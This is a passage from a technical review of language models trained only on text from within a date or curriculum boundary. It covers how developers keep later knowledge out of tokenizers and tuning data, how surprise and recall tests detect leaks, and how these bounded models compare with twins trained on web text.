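The list of tokens therefore contains a little information about the text it came from. Li and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Kocur all built their tokenizers from their own filtered collections to keep out information from other texts. Kelly and colleagues appear not to have done so. Their vocabulary has 50,304 entries for every cutoff year, which looks like the 50,257 entries of GPT-2, a 2019 model, rounded up for faster computation.

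The tokenizer is probably the least important of these routes. A model that never sees the token for "internet" in its training text has no way to learn what the word means. At most, the token's existence suggests that the word was common somewhere. But a tokenizer is easy to build, so there is little reason not to build one from the designated texts alone.

### Writing questions and answers without a modern author

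Post-training usually requires thousands of questions paired with good answers. Existing collections come from modern people or models, so using them would undo some of the filtering. The projects differ in how much they let a modern model contribute.

Luo and colleagues set the strictest limit. They took passages from before 1913 and required every answer to consist of words from its passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou". If *V(p)* is the set of words in passage *p* and *A* is the list of function words, each word of the answer must belong to

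*V(p)* ∪ *A*

Numbers must also appear in the passage. A program discarded every answer that broke the rule, though it allowed for small changes in word form and for scanning errors, such as a word split by a line break. Luo and colleagues call the method *lexically grounded* instruction tuning.

For the invented pump manual, the rule would reject "600 kilopascals" because neither word is in the manual. It would accept "The maximum pressure closes the valve", which uses only the manual's words but makes a claim that is not in the manual. The rule therefore controls vocabulary but does not make an answer grounded. That suits its purpose of keeping modern words and style out of the examples. Luo and colleagues argue that removing modern facts is not enough, because a modern model's writing style also reflects its period. The rule also depends on correct dates, since a passage from a misdated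 journal would supply modern words that the program would then accept.

For the first set of 1,000 examples, a modern model, Claude Opus, still wrote a question to fit each answer, and people checked the questions for modern knowledge. Another 30 examples were longer dialogues from sources such as catechisms, Dickens and parliamentary debates.

Luo and colleagues then trained TypewriterLM on the 1,000 examples in reverse, so that it learned to write a question for a given answer. This produced a second set of 287,860 examples with questions written by a model from inside the boundary. A modern model only removed the incoherent ones. This is a good example of using a modern model sparingly, but the result was not perfectly clean. The version of TypewriterLM trained on the second set is the one that knew about the International Labour Organization, and it is unknown whether that fact came from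 pretraining or tuning.

### Modern judges and modern writers

Levine and colleagues also started with period sources. Etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias have a regular structure, so a program can turn them into questions and answers, and talkie first learned to reply from these. The next two stages used modern models.

In the second stage, talkie responded to prompts for tasks such as summarising a document or carrying on a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and training made talkie more likely to give the kind it preferred. The judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In the third stage, Levine and colleagues trained talkie further on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

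A judge passes less information to the bounded model than an author does, because choosing between two answers conveys at most one bit and the bounded model writes the answers itself. But many choices in the same direction add up. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version of talkie spoke in "listicles", the numbered lists of modern web articles, which it did not learn from older sources such as an 1859 etiquette manual. A judge could pass on facts in the same way if it consistently preferred guesses that turned out to be true. Levine and colleagues accept that modern feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically" and hope to use bounded models as judges in future.

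The conversations in the third stage exposed talkie to more modern influence, since Claude wrote half of each one. Even if training rewarded only talkie's half, talkie was learning to reply to a modern speaker.

LittleLearner depends more heavily on text from a modern language model. Google's Gemini Flash had rewritten 9% of the text used in the final phase of pretraining, mostly mathematics. Li and colleagues then tuned the model on 108,000 word problems with worked solutions and 526,000 questions about reading passages, also from Gemini. They restricted all of it to the elementary curriculum. They report that without some of this material in pretraining, neither LittleLearner nor a comparison model trained on unfiltered web text could be tuned into a coherent assistant.

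That finding makes it harder to describe LittleLearner as a model trained only on elementary-school text. Its facts may come from that text, but the way it explains a sum comes partly from a broadly trained model. This may not matter for research on what a model can learn from limited facts, but it would matter for a model meant to reason only with the methods of its designated texts.

### Screening modern examples for later knowledge

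Developers of finance models used a cheaper method, screening existing collections of modern examples. They need a cutoff date for the training text because they test trading strategies on old news. If that text revealed which companies later did well, the model would make a strategy look better than it was.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 to check each example for anything that appeared after 1999, and for subjects that existed earlier but became important only later. For example, an answer that picks Google as the most promising company of 1998 mentions nothing from after that year, but few people would have given it then. The researchers kept an example only if GPT-4.1 found no later knowledge and reported the highest possible confidence in that verdict. More than 425,000 examples passed.

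Kelly and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, and instead asked it whether the text states facts that could become outdated. They kept the examples it classified as "timeless", about 89% of some 742,000. This filter removed almost none of the mathematics examples and about 15% of the examples in the general instruction collections.

A fact can be timeless in this sense and still be new. The prompt gives "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as an example of a timeless statement, because it will never stop being true. But React 18, a version of a programming tool, came out in 2022, and the prompt mentions no cutoff year, so a model with a 2013 cutoff could learn about it during tuning. This leak probably does little harm to a model that reads financial news, but the same test would allow the result of any finished discovery.

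The prompt also lists the boiling point of water as timeless, which is right for a cutoff date but would be wrong for the pump manual. A developer with a different kind of boundary therefore could not simply reuse the filter.

He and colleagues give a formal condition for a clean test. Let *T* = 1 if a text is in the training collection and *D* = 1 if it is in the set of later texts used for the test. The condition is

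Pr(*T* = 1 | *D* = 1) = Pr(*T* = 1)

Knowing that a text belongs to the test should not help predict whether the model was trained on it. He et al. argue that pretraining and tuning both meet this condition because neither includes text from after the cutoff.

For pretraining, the argument depends on the publication dates being right, and He and colleagues acknowledge that some may be wrong. The argument is weaker for tuning, because GPT-3, a model from 2020, generated 67,136 of the examples. Their text is therefore later than 1999, even where the knowledge in it is not. The condition also compares whole texts, so it can miss a tuning example that contains the same fact as a 2008 news article but shares no sentence with it. In that case, only GPT-4.1's screening can keep the fact out of the model. He and colleagues describe the screening as highly effective but "not theoretically flawless".

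## Testing a bounded model for outside knowledge

Filters miss some outside text, so developers also need to test the finished model. They can measure how well it predicts text about things outside the boundary (a surprise test) or ask it about those things (a recall test).

### Measuring surprise in bits per byte

As a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to each token that might come next. If the tokens that do come next had low probabilities, the text is unfamiliar to the model, or "surprising". Researchers measure this in *bits per byte*. For a text of *n* tokens to which the model gave the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

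bits per byte = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ (ln 2 × length in bytes)

Dividing the sum by ln 2 converts it into bits. A token with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits, because 8 is 2³. Dividing by the length in bytes lets us compare texts of different lengths, and models that split text into different tokens. In plain English text, each letter or space takes one byte.

The table works this out for "The Berlin Wall falls", which is 21 bytes long. The probabilities are invented.

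| Token | Model that has read about the event | Model that has not |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) |
| Berlin | 1/1,024 (10 bits) | 1/1,024 (10 bits) |
| Wall | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/4,096 (12 bits) |
| falls | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/64 (6 bits) |
| Total | 16 bits | 31 bits |
| Bits per byte | 0.76 | 1.48 |

Most of the difference comes from the word "Wall". Text from before 1931 contains both "Berlin" and "wall", but a model trained on it has no basis for predicting "Wall" right after "Berlin".

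Luo and colleagues ran this test on HISTORY-EVENT, their collection of 2,344 short descriptions of events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. They gave each model a fixed opening phrase followed by an event's description and year, and scored only the description and year. The table shows the average bits per byte for events before and after each model's cutoff. The TypewriterLM version is the one tuned on the larger, self-generated set of examples.

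| Model | Cutoff | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (instruction-tuned) | 1930 | 1.320 | 1.870 |
| TypewriterLM (self-instruct) | 1913 | 1.227 | 1.616 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (broad model) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

Surprise rises by 42% for talkie and 32% for TypewriterLM. Llama's results count against the explanation that later events are harder to predict. Its surprise, plotted by decade, stays flat through 1913 and 1930 and falls slightly towards the present. The rise in its row of the table comes from only 38 events after 2023, its own cutoff. Levine and colleagues found a similar pattern for talkie with nearly 5,000 descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprise rose after 1930, most of all for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

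The curves do not locate the boundary exactly, because in Luo and colleagues' test they start to rise shortly before the cutoff. Books about events appear after a delay, so a collection that ends in 1913 presumably contains little about 1912. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes a related problem in tests of forecasting. A model's training text legitimately contains more information about the time around its cutoff than about later years, so its scores can fall after the cutoff whether or not any later text leaked in. Likewise, a rise in surprise would appear both in a clean model and in one with some leaks.

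### A matched control for LittleLearner

Llama differs from the historical models in its amount of training as well as its cutoff. Li and colleagues compared LittleLearner with a closer control, a model of the same size that they trained by the same recipe on unfiltered educational web pages. They tested both on CLEAR, a set of passages ranked by difficulty from teachers' judgements. LittleLearner's bits per byte rose steadily as the passages became harder. The control's stayed comparatively flat and close to Gemma 2B's, a Google model trained on 2 trillion tokens. Since LittleLearner and the control differ only in their training text, the gap between their results must come from that text.

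The filters removed many passages with long sentences, so a hard passage may surprise LittleLearner through its style as much as through its subject matter. In a second test, Li and colleagues measured surprise on what students wrote in real mathematics tutoring sessions. This is better evidence because the style presumably changes less from topic to topic. LittleLearner did about as well as the other two models on elementary topics, and increasingly badly on later ones.

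*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much style can affect such scores. It uses questions built from texts of 1831–1930 and checks whether a model gives the genuine answer a higher probability than several wrong ones. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, the base version of talkie, before post-training, picked the genuine answer 39.5% of the time. Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger broad model, picked it 10.8% of the time. Broad models can do worse than random guessing on these questions because they assign higher probability to modern-sounding wrong answers than to authentic ones. This problem affects HISTORY-EVENT less because all its descriptions come from present-day Wikipedia.

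### How Kocur tested the Polish models

Kocur kept style constant by writing all the test sentences by hand in the manner of the period. Half contained one of 14 terms from after 1918, and the other half contained one of 14 terms in use before then. Kocur scored the Wieszcz-XIX models and two modern Polish models on these sentences. None of the models had been post-trained.

| Model | Period terms | Later terms | Difference |
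|---|---|---|---|
| Wieszcz-XIX (349 million parameters) | 0.886 | 3.947 | +3.061 |
| Bielik (1.6 billion) | 1.390 | 1.263 | −0.127 |
| papuGaPT2 (124 million) | 1.502 | 1.222 | −0.280 |

Wieszcz-XIX predicts the period terms better than the modern models do and the later terms far worse. A model that was simply worse at Polish would have higher scores than the others in both columns, so this pattern is good evidence that the training text made the difference. A smaller Wieszcz-XIX model with 107 million parameters, close to papuGaPT2 in size, had almost the same gap, at 3.130.

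One weakness was that the later terms came from the list Kocur had used to filter the training text, so they were bound to be unfamiliar to the model. Kocur therefore repeated the test with 14 terms that had not been used in the filtering, including the Polish words for penicillin, radar and helicopter. The average was 3.997 bits per byte, almost the same as before.

The test works much better for new words than for new combinations of old ones. "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, scored 8.17 bits per byte. "Druga wojna światowa", the Second World War, scored only 0.73, less than the average period term, because each of its three words was ordinary in 1900. A low score on that phrase is therefore almost no evidence that the model's training data mentioned the war.

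Kocur also gave the model eight unfinished sentences that call for a fact from after 1918. It completed them fluently, using the closest material it had learned. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described it as a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and described it as a union of dynasties. These answers are more direct evidence than an average score that the model lacks knowledge of later events, though eight sentences cover little.

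### Why a few leaks disappear in the average

Information about Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations leaked into talkie, yet its surprise curve looks much as it would without leaks, because averaging hides them. If 9 of 1,025 events from 1931 onward were as unsurprising to talkie as earlier events, its average surprise for the later events would fall by only about 0.005 bits per byte, compared with a total rise of 0.55 between the earlier and later events.

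Comparing 28 terms would not reveal the later translations in Kocur's training text either. A surprise test can show that a boundary exists, but finding individual leaks requires asking the model about specific facts.

### Asking the model about later events

For their recall test, Luo and colleagues turned the events in HISTORY-EVENT into questions. They first removed 196 events whose descriptions contained a year, which left 2,148. Each question quotes an event's description, asks whether the model knows the event, and tells it to explain the event and give the year. They tried the questions on a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and kept the 1,744 events for which it gave the right year and showed that it knew the event.

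The same Gemini model graded the answers in two ways. The strict grade requires the right year and correct information beyond what the question states. The loose grade requires only some correct, specific detail beyond the question. Correct answers about events before the cutoff show competence, while those about later events count as leakage.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, loose | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, loose |
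|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (instruction-tuned) | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| talkie (base) | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM (self-instruct) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM, the earlier model trained on London texts of 1800–1875, has the cleanest record in the table, with no leaked facts detected. But it gave a loosely correct answer about only two of the 394 events it could legitimately have learned about. A model that reproduces so little about its own period would rarely reproduce a leaked fact, so this result is not evidence that its training collection was clean.

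The two versions of talkie support the same conclusion. They have the same pretraining, but the base version only continues text and is bad at answering questions. Tuning raised loose recall of permitted events from 8.8% to 53.3% and tripled the leakage rate. Talkie probably learned most of the leaked facts in pretraining, and tuning let it state them.

The complete system that people will use therefore needs testing, not only the base model. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) require this of research that uses historical models, because prompts, search tools and safety filters can also bring in later information. They add that asking a model whether it knows anything later cannot establish whether it does.

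### Leakage as a share of permitted recall

A fairer comparison divides a model's leakage by its recall of permitted events:

relative leakage = loose score after the cutoff ÷ loose score before the cutoff

Luo and colleagues do not report this ratio, but their published percentages give 0.9 ÷ 53.3, or about 1.7%, for the tuned talkie and 0.6 ÷ 20.3, or about 3.0%, for TypewriterLM. The tuned talkie leaks more in raw terms, but TypewriterLM leaks more relative to what it can recall. If TimeCapsuleLLM leaked at TypewriterLM's relative rate, it would answer only about 0.2 of its 1,350 later questions correctly on average, so it would probably score zero.

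These ratios are based on nine leaked events for talkie and seven for TypewriterLM. With so few, chance could have roughly doubled or halved either ratio, so the test cannot establish which model leaks more. The ratios also do not measure the share of later text in the training collection. A permitted event may appear in hundreds of books and a leaked one in a single misdated volume, which would make the leaked event harder to recall.

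The questions before and after the cutoff are also about different events, which may not be equally well known. A matched twin avoids this problem because both models answer the same questions. Li and colleagues used one when they asked LittleLearner science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Its accuracy dropped sharply on material above Grade 5, while the unfiltered twin did about equally well at both levels. Levine and colleagues have a twin of talkie trained on web text, so they could make a similar comparison on HISTORY-EVENT.

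Smaller tests are more likely to miss a leak by chance. He and colleagues asked their finance models to name US presidents and major events. The models correctly named 76 of 80 major events from before their cutoffs and nothing from after them, which He and colleagues interpret as no evidence of leakage. This result is more informative than TimeCapsuleLLM's zero because the models did so well on events from before their cutoffs. Still, if a model could correctly answer 1% of all questions about later events, a test of 100 such questions would miss the leak more than a third of the time.

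### A modern model as examiner

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that using Gemini to choose the questions biases the test towards events that a modern model can recall. HISTORY-EVENT can therefore miss leaks about more obscure subjects. For example, a model trained on a misdated volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* is likely to learn more about mines than about the founding of Czechoslovakia, but HISTORY-EVENT has few questions about mines.

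Grading errors matter more when leaks are this rare. If Gemini wrongly accepted 1% of talkie's bad answers about later events, it would produce about ten false leaks, more than the nine it found. Underwood and colleagues checked their own AI judge on answers they knew to be right or wrong, and its average error rates were below 5%. That is accurate enough to separate a model that scores 20% from one that scores 50%, but not to measure a leak rate below 1%. A person could read all nine cases.

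Some correct answers would not be leaks. The question states that the event happened, and a model that reads "New Deal begins in America" might guess a plausible detail from the words. A loose grade would count a lucky guess as a leak, but the strict grade excludes most such guesses. The opposite error can occur with events before the cutoff. As Luo and colleagues note, a correct answer about an old event may come from a modern account of it, and the test would then count a leak as competence.

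### Values, style and inference

Neither test would find social values from after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues say that detecting them requires specific questions and someone to judge the answers. Yakura and colleagues asked talkie such questions for an experiment on how people today see the past. They took 12 questions from opinion surveys, the earliest from 1936, and turned them into unfinished sentences for talkie to complete with a verdict and a reason. When the sentence was about spanking a child who misbehaves, one completion was "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". The researchers sampled many completions for each sentence and favoured the position that talkie took most often.

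That answer fits the period, but this doesn't rule out modern influence. People in 1930 disagreed with one another, so a more lenient answer could come from a period book or from the modern model that judged talkie's replies during tuning. To tell these two sources apart, a tester would need to know how often each view appears in the training text.

Style is easier to measure, but it is poor evidence of what a model knows. Underwood and colleagues trained one classifier to estimate when a passage was written and another to distinguish authentic period text from text by a language model. On their scales, 100 means that a model's answers match genuine passages. The tuned talkie scored 87.7 for date and 32.1 for authenticity. GPT-6 Astra, a broad model with extensive knowledge of the years after 1930, scored 99.3 and 23.7. Astra matched the requested date better than a model trained on period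 text, so a high date score does not show that a model lacks later knowledge. Talkie's low authenticity score probably doesn't come from its modern tuning, because the base version scored almost the same, at 32.6.

The hardest leak to detect is a fact that affects an answer without appearing in it. If a finance model with a 2007 cutoff were trained on one misdated article about the 2008 collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, it might fail every question about the collapse and still rate the bank's bonds as riskier than the news of 2007 justified. To detect this, a tester would have to train a second model without the article and compare the two models' ratings.

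## What bounded models can and cannot do

Restricting the training text keeps outside knowledge out of a model, but it may also make the model worse at the material inside the boundary. The best evidence comes from comparing a bounded model with one trained the same way on ordinary web text. The bounded model can match the web-trained model on material inside the boundary, but researchers have had little success in adding skills that the training text did not teach.

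### School mathematics with and without the filters

LittleLearner and its unfiltered counterpart each have 5 billion parameters and were trained on about 80 billion tokens. Li and colleagues tested both on MathCAMPS, a set of computer-generated problems that each match one standard in the US mathematics curriculum. The models did about equally well up to Grade 5. Above that, LittleLearner fell further behind with each increase in difficulty.

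Li and colleagues removed some problems that would have obscured this result. When the correct answer appeared in the question itself, the models scored up to 23 times as high, because they often just restated the question and the grading program found the answer there. One Grade 6 standard consisted of Grade 3 subtraction, such as how many grapes a farmer has left after selling 78 of 414. The remaining harder problems are no more difficult to read than the elementary ones. They average 23 words, compared with 28 for the elementary problems, and both groups score just over Grade 5 on a standard readability formula. LittleLearner's failures above Grade 5 are therefore unlikely to come from the wording.

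A model might have a skill but use it unreliably, so Li and colleagues also gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that is right only once in 200 tries has a 99% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. Both models stopped gaining after about 100 attempts, and LittleLearner still trailed its twin on Grade 8 problems. The size of the remaining gap is unclear because the paper's main text reports that LittleLearner solved fewer than half as many Grade 8 problems as its twin, while an appendix reports about two-thirds of the twin's performance.

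Both figures are higher than the word "boundary" might suggest. With so many attempts, some successes are probably lucky, although Li and colleagues tried to limit this by dropping standards with fewer than 30 different correct answers. On a single attempt, LittleLearner rarely succeeds above Grade 5. After tuning on worked examples, it solved 34.0% of the elementary problems and 6.0% of the harder ones.

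The twin is also a small model and does poorly on harder mathematics too. In a test with 2-billion-parameter versions, the twin solved 4.6% of the problems above Grade 5 and LittleLearner solved 1.1%. Li and colleagues also tested a tokenizer that made every digit a separate token, which makes arithmetic easier to learn. The twin's score rose to 10.3% but LittleLearner's rose to only 1.8%, so poor handling of numbers had been limiting the twin, while LittleLearner had a more basic problem.

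The boundary does not match a child's level in every respect. LittleLearner is better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although children learn to divide by one-digit numbers first. It also does better on Grade 7 decimal problems when they are worded as stories rather than given as bare arithmetic, while the twin does almost equally well on both. Filtering the text therefore cannot give a curriculum designer a model that fails exactly where a ten-year-old would.

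A model can answer a question even when its training didn't cover the subject. Asked about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, LittleLearner replied that it is "a cat with two faces". It described *E* = *mc*² as a mathematical constant and as a famous character from the Star Wars films. These answers came from the base version, which had no training in declining questions. Similarly, a developer who trains a model only on a pump manual should expect it to invent an answer about the boiling point of water unless something else teaches it to decline.

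### Why a narrow subject helps a small model

Li and colleagues trained LittleLearner and its twin at three sizes. At the smallest size, 0.6 billion parameters, LittleLearner was better than the twin at elementary mathematics. The researchers think this is because a small model has limited capacity, and the twin has to use some of it for algebra and calculus, while LittleLearner can use all of it for elementary material. LittleLearner's working was also more focused. The advantage disappeared at larger sizes, presumably because the twin then had room for both.

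Part of the explanation may also be that LittleLearner trained on much more elementary text than its twin, since both models processed the same total amount of text. If a tenth of the unfiltered pages were at elementary level, the twin would have trained on about 8 billion tokens of such text and LittleLearner on 80 billion. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this difference from the effect of capacity. Training the twin for long enough to match LittleLearner's amount of elementary text would help separate them, although the twin would then also train on far more of everything else.

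In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained models from scratch only on records of AI coding agents at work, including the commands they ran and the edits they made. Chai tested the models on 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing real problems in existing software. A model with 905 million parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, solved 34 of the tasks, and one with 22.8 million, counted the same way, solved 3.

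This is strong evidence that a model can learn a demanding skill from a narrow type of text, but it doesn't show that the skill can arise without broad training somewhere. Chai used no larger model as a teacher, but the agents in the records presumably ran on broadly trained models that had already learned to program. A pump manual contains no comparable record of someone reading it and answering questions about it.

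### Attempts to extend LittleLearner

If a small restricted model is good at elementary mathematics, a developer might hope to add what it lacks later. Li and colleagues tried this by making the model larger, training it with rewards and putting examples in its input.

Increasing LittleLearner's size from 0.6 billion to 5 billion parameters improved its scores greatly on elementary problems and somewhat on Grade 6 and 7 problems, which often extend elementary arithmetic. Its single-attempt score on Grade 8 problems stayed close to zero at every size. The larger models could learn more from the training text, but that text did not contain Grade 8 mathematics.

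Li and colleagues next used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In the usual version of the method, an attempt with reward *r* gets the weight

(*r* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

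One copy of LittleLearner was trained with reinforcement learning on elementary problems only, and another on problems from all grades. Both improved at elementary mathematics. Above Grade 5 they improved only slightly, and the copy trained on all grades did no better than the other. The twin improved much more above Grade 5, so reinforcement learning widened the gap between it and LittleLearner.

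The training procedure accounts for at least part of this failure. Li and colleagues regularly updated the practice set to include only problems that LittleLearner currently solved between 1 and 15 times out of 16. This is sensible, since the model learns nothing from the others, but it means that LittleLearner never practised on problems it could not already solve occasionally. The experiment shows that rewards could not create the missing skill, but LittleLearner might still learn algebra from an algebra textbook, which nobody gave it.

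Finally, Li and colleagues put three solved problems in the input before each question. They tried several styles with the tuned model.

| Examples in the input | Elementary problems solved | Harder problems solved | Average length of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% | 352 characters |
| Solutions in full sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% | 374 characters |
| Equations only | 17.0% | 1.6% | 99 characters |
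| Final answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% | 41 characters |

LittleLearner copied the form of the examples without learning the method. Short examples led to short answers, and more of these were wrong because they left no room for intermediate steps. Written explanations, such as a step-by-step account of how to divide 3,432 by 12, changed neither its answers nor its score.

It is unclear how directly this tested the harder material. Li and colleagues say in one place that they wrote three examples for every standard, but in another that they wrote them for 43 elementary standards, so some of the harder questions may have come with examples of easier mathematics. They also acknowledge that models of this size may be worse than the largest ones at learning from their input. Still, a developer can't assume that a page of instructions will make up for a subject missing from pretraining.

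### talkie and its modern twin

A cutoff date excludes different things than a school curriculum does. Text from before 1931 includes algebra, law, chemistry and a lot of argument, so a model trained on it should lack later facts but have most general skills. Levine and colleagues tested this by comparing talkie, which was trained on such text, with a model of the same design that was trained on modern web text using the same amount of computation.

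The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and numeracy. Talkie was clearly worse on tests of knowledge, partly because many of the questions are about things that did not exist in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap.

The other half of the gap is harder to interpret, because talkie's text differs from its twin's in more than date. Levine and colleagues suspect that this half comes from transcription errors and from the mix of subjects in old print. The effect of transcription errors could easily be large. If the 70% learning efficiency they measured for cleaned scans applies to talkie, it learned about as much from its 260 billion tokens as it would have from 180 billion clean ones. The modern twin was trained on web text, which needs no scanning. The comparison therefore measures how much performance a model loses by training on old books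 as they now exist in digital form, which is probably more than it would lose just by not knowing about the years after 1930.

Other researchers can download the twin from the talkie page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and try to separate these causes.

Training talkie only on period text does not give it expert knowledge of its period either. On Underwood and colleagues' questions drawn from texts of 1831–1930, the tuned version of talkie scored 22.6 for knowledge when it had to write its own answers. Qwen 2.5 7B, a broad model about half its size, scored 25.5, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. The broad models were presumably trained on many of the same old books and on what later writers said about them. For a history question with a factual answer, a large broad model is the better choice unless later knowledge would spoil the result.

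Levine and colleagues also tested a skill that postdates the cutoff. They showed talkie and other models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models did far worse than matching models trained on the web, which contains plenty of code, but the historical models' scores rose slowly with size.

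Every correct program talkie wrote was either a single line or a slightly altered copy of an example. In the best case, the input contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by copying the line and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but with 100 attempts, a lucky change of one character is also possible. Even if talkie did understand the task, only the notation was new, because ciphers and subtraction are much older than 1931. The result is compatible with LittleLearner's failure, since talkie could combine an unfamiliar notation with an idea from its training text.

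A larger model could show how far this goes. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training one comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT. Underwood and colleagues' September tests still used the 13-billion-parameter versions of talkie. Other bounded models published since April, such as TypewriterLM and Kocur's Wieszcz-XIX, are smaller.

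### How the wording of a test changes the result

Luo and colleagues had no broadly trained twin for TypewriterLM, so they compared it with other historical models and two broad ones, GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and the much stronger Qwen3-4B (2025). The ARC tests consist of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a description of everyday activity. Guessing would get about 25% of the answers right on each test.

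| Model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, modern topics removed | HellaSwag, rewritten in old style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (3.3 billion) | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM (7.2 billion) | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie (13 billion) | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
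| Qwen3-4B | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

On the original tests, the historical models need many more parameters to match the broad ones. TypewriterLM has more than four times as many as GPT-2 XL but scores lower on all three tests. The near tie on ARC-Challenge mainly shows that the test is too hard for either model, since both score only about 3 points above guessing. Luo and colleagues instead take it as a sign that TypewriterLM can reason.

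The last two columns separate two ways a modern test can be unfair to a historical model. Luo and colleagues first removed HellaSwag questions about modern subjects, which left 5,362 of 10,042, on topics such as cooking, fishing and family life. This hardly changed the scores. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite questions from this set in an older setting and style, which produced 2,048 rewritten questions. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

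The change of style cut Qwen3-4B's lead over TypewriterLM from 30 points to 14, and its lead over talkie from 15 to less than 2. It also cut GPT-2 XL's lead over TypewriterLM from 12 points to about 1. Talkie's score rose by only 1 point, which may be chance, so nearly all of the narrowing between talkie and Qwen3-4B came from the drop in Qwen3-4B's score.

The rewritten test favours models trained on old prose, just as the original favours those trained on modern prose. It also covers fewer questions, and Claude may have made some of them harder or easier. The true difference in common sense probably lies between the two results. But much of what looks like lost competence in a historical model is unfamiliarity with modern prose, and this affects anyone who evaluates a bounded model with a standard benchmark. A model trained on maintenance manuals might likewise fail a question in conversational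 English but answer the same question when it is written in the style of a manual.

This seems to conflict with talkie's results, where removing anachronistic questions did help, but the tests differ. Levine and colleagues' comparison included tests of knowledge, and talkie cannot answer questions about later inventions. HellaSwag rarely depends on knowing a particular fact.

Restricting the vocabulary of post-training examples may also make a model's responses worse. TypewriterLM learned to answer questions from examples whose answers used only words from old passages, while GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern model wrote freely. On 376 prompts that a historical model could reasonably answer, an AI judge preferred TypewriterLM's response to GPT-1900's 46.5% of the time after tuning on the smaller set of examples, and 42.0% after tuning on the larger one. Luo and colleagues consider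 this competitive. But TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters and beats GPT-1900 on every test in the table, so the vocabulary restriction may have hurt its responses more than these percentages indicate.

### Missing facts and missing skills

Li and colleagues' examples and explanations did not help LittleLearner above Grade 5, but another experiment suggests that whether new material in the input helps a bounded model depends on what the model is missing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text about a hazardous area of biology. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. All the models, including an unfiltered one for comparison, trained on the same number of tokens.

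The filtered models lacked knowledge of the removed subject and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. Further training on that subject restored the knowledge only slowly. But the filtered models could use the relevant information when the researchers supplied it in the input.

A model trained on filtered text cannot produce the excluded facts from its weights, but it can still read a document and answer from it. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a weakness because a search tool can return what the filter removed, and they recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. For someone building an assistant for a pump manual, this behavior is close to ideal.

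The difference probably comes from what remained in the training text. O'Brien and colleagues' models were trained on about 90% of a broad collection, including general science, so they already had concepts and methods for using a supplied fact. LittleLearner's filters removed whole methods, such as algebra, along with everything that depends on them. Someone who knows some engineering can use a pressure limit as soon as a colleague mentions it, but reading one worked example is rarely enough to learn algebra.

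The two experiments also differ in training and in what they tested. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens, about seven times as many as Li and colleagues, and a model's ability to use its input improves with training. They also tested knowledge, while Li and colleagues tested calculation. A better comparison would give LittleLearner a short passage about Schrödinger's cat and then ask it what Schrödinger's cat is. If it answered correctly, the earlier failures would be limited to skills and would not extend to new material in general. Li and colleagues list the use of retrieved documents as future work.

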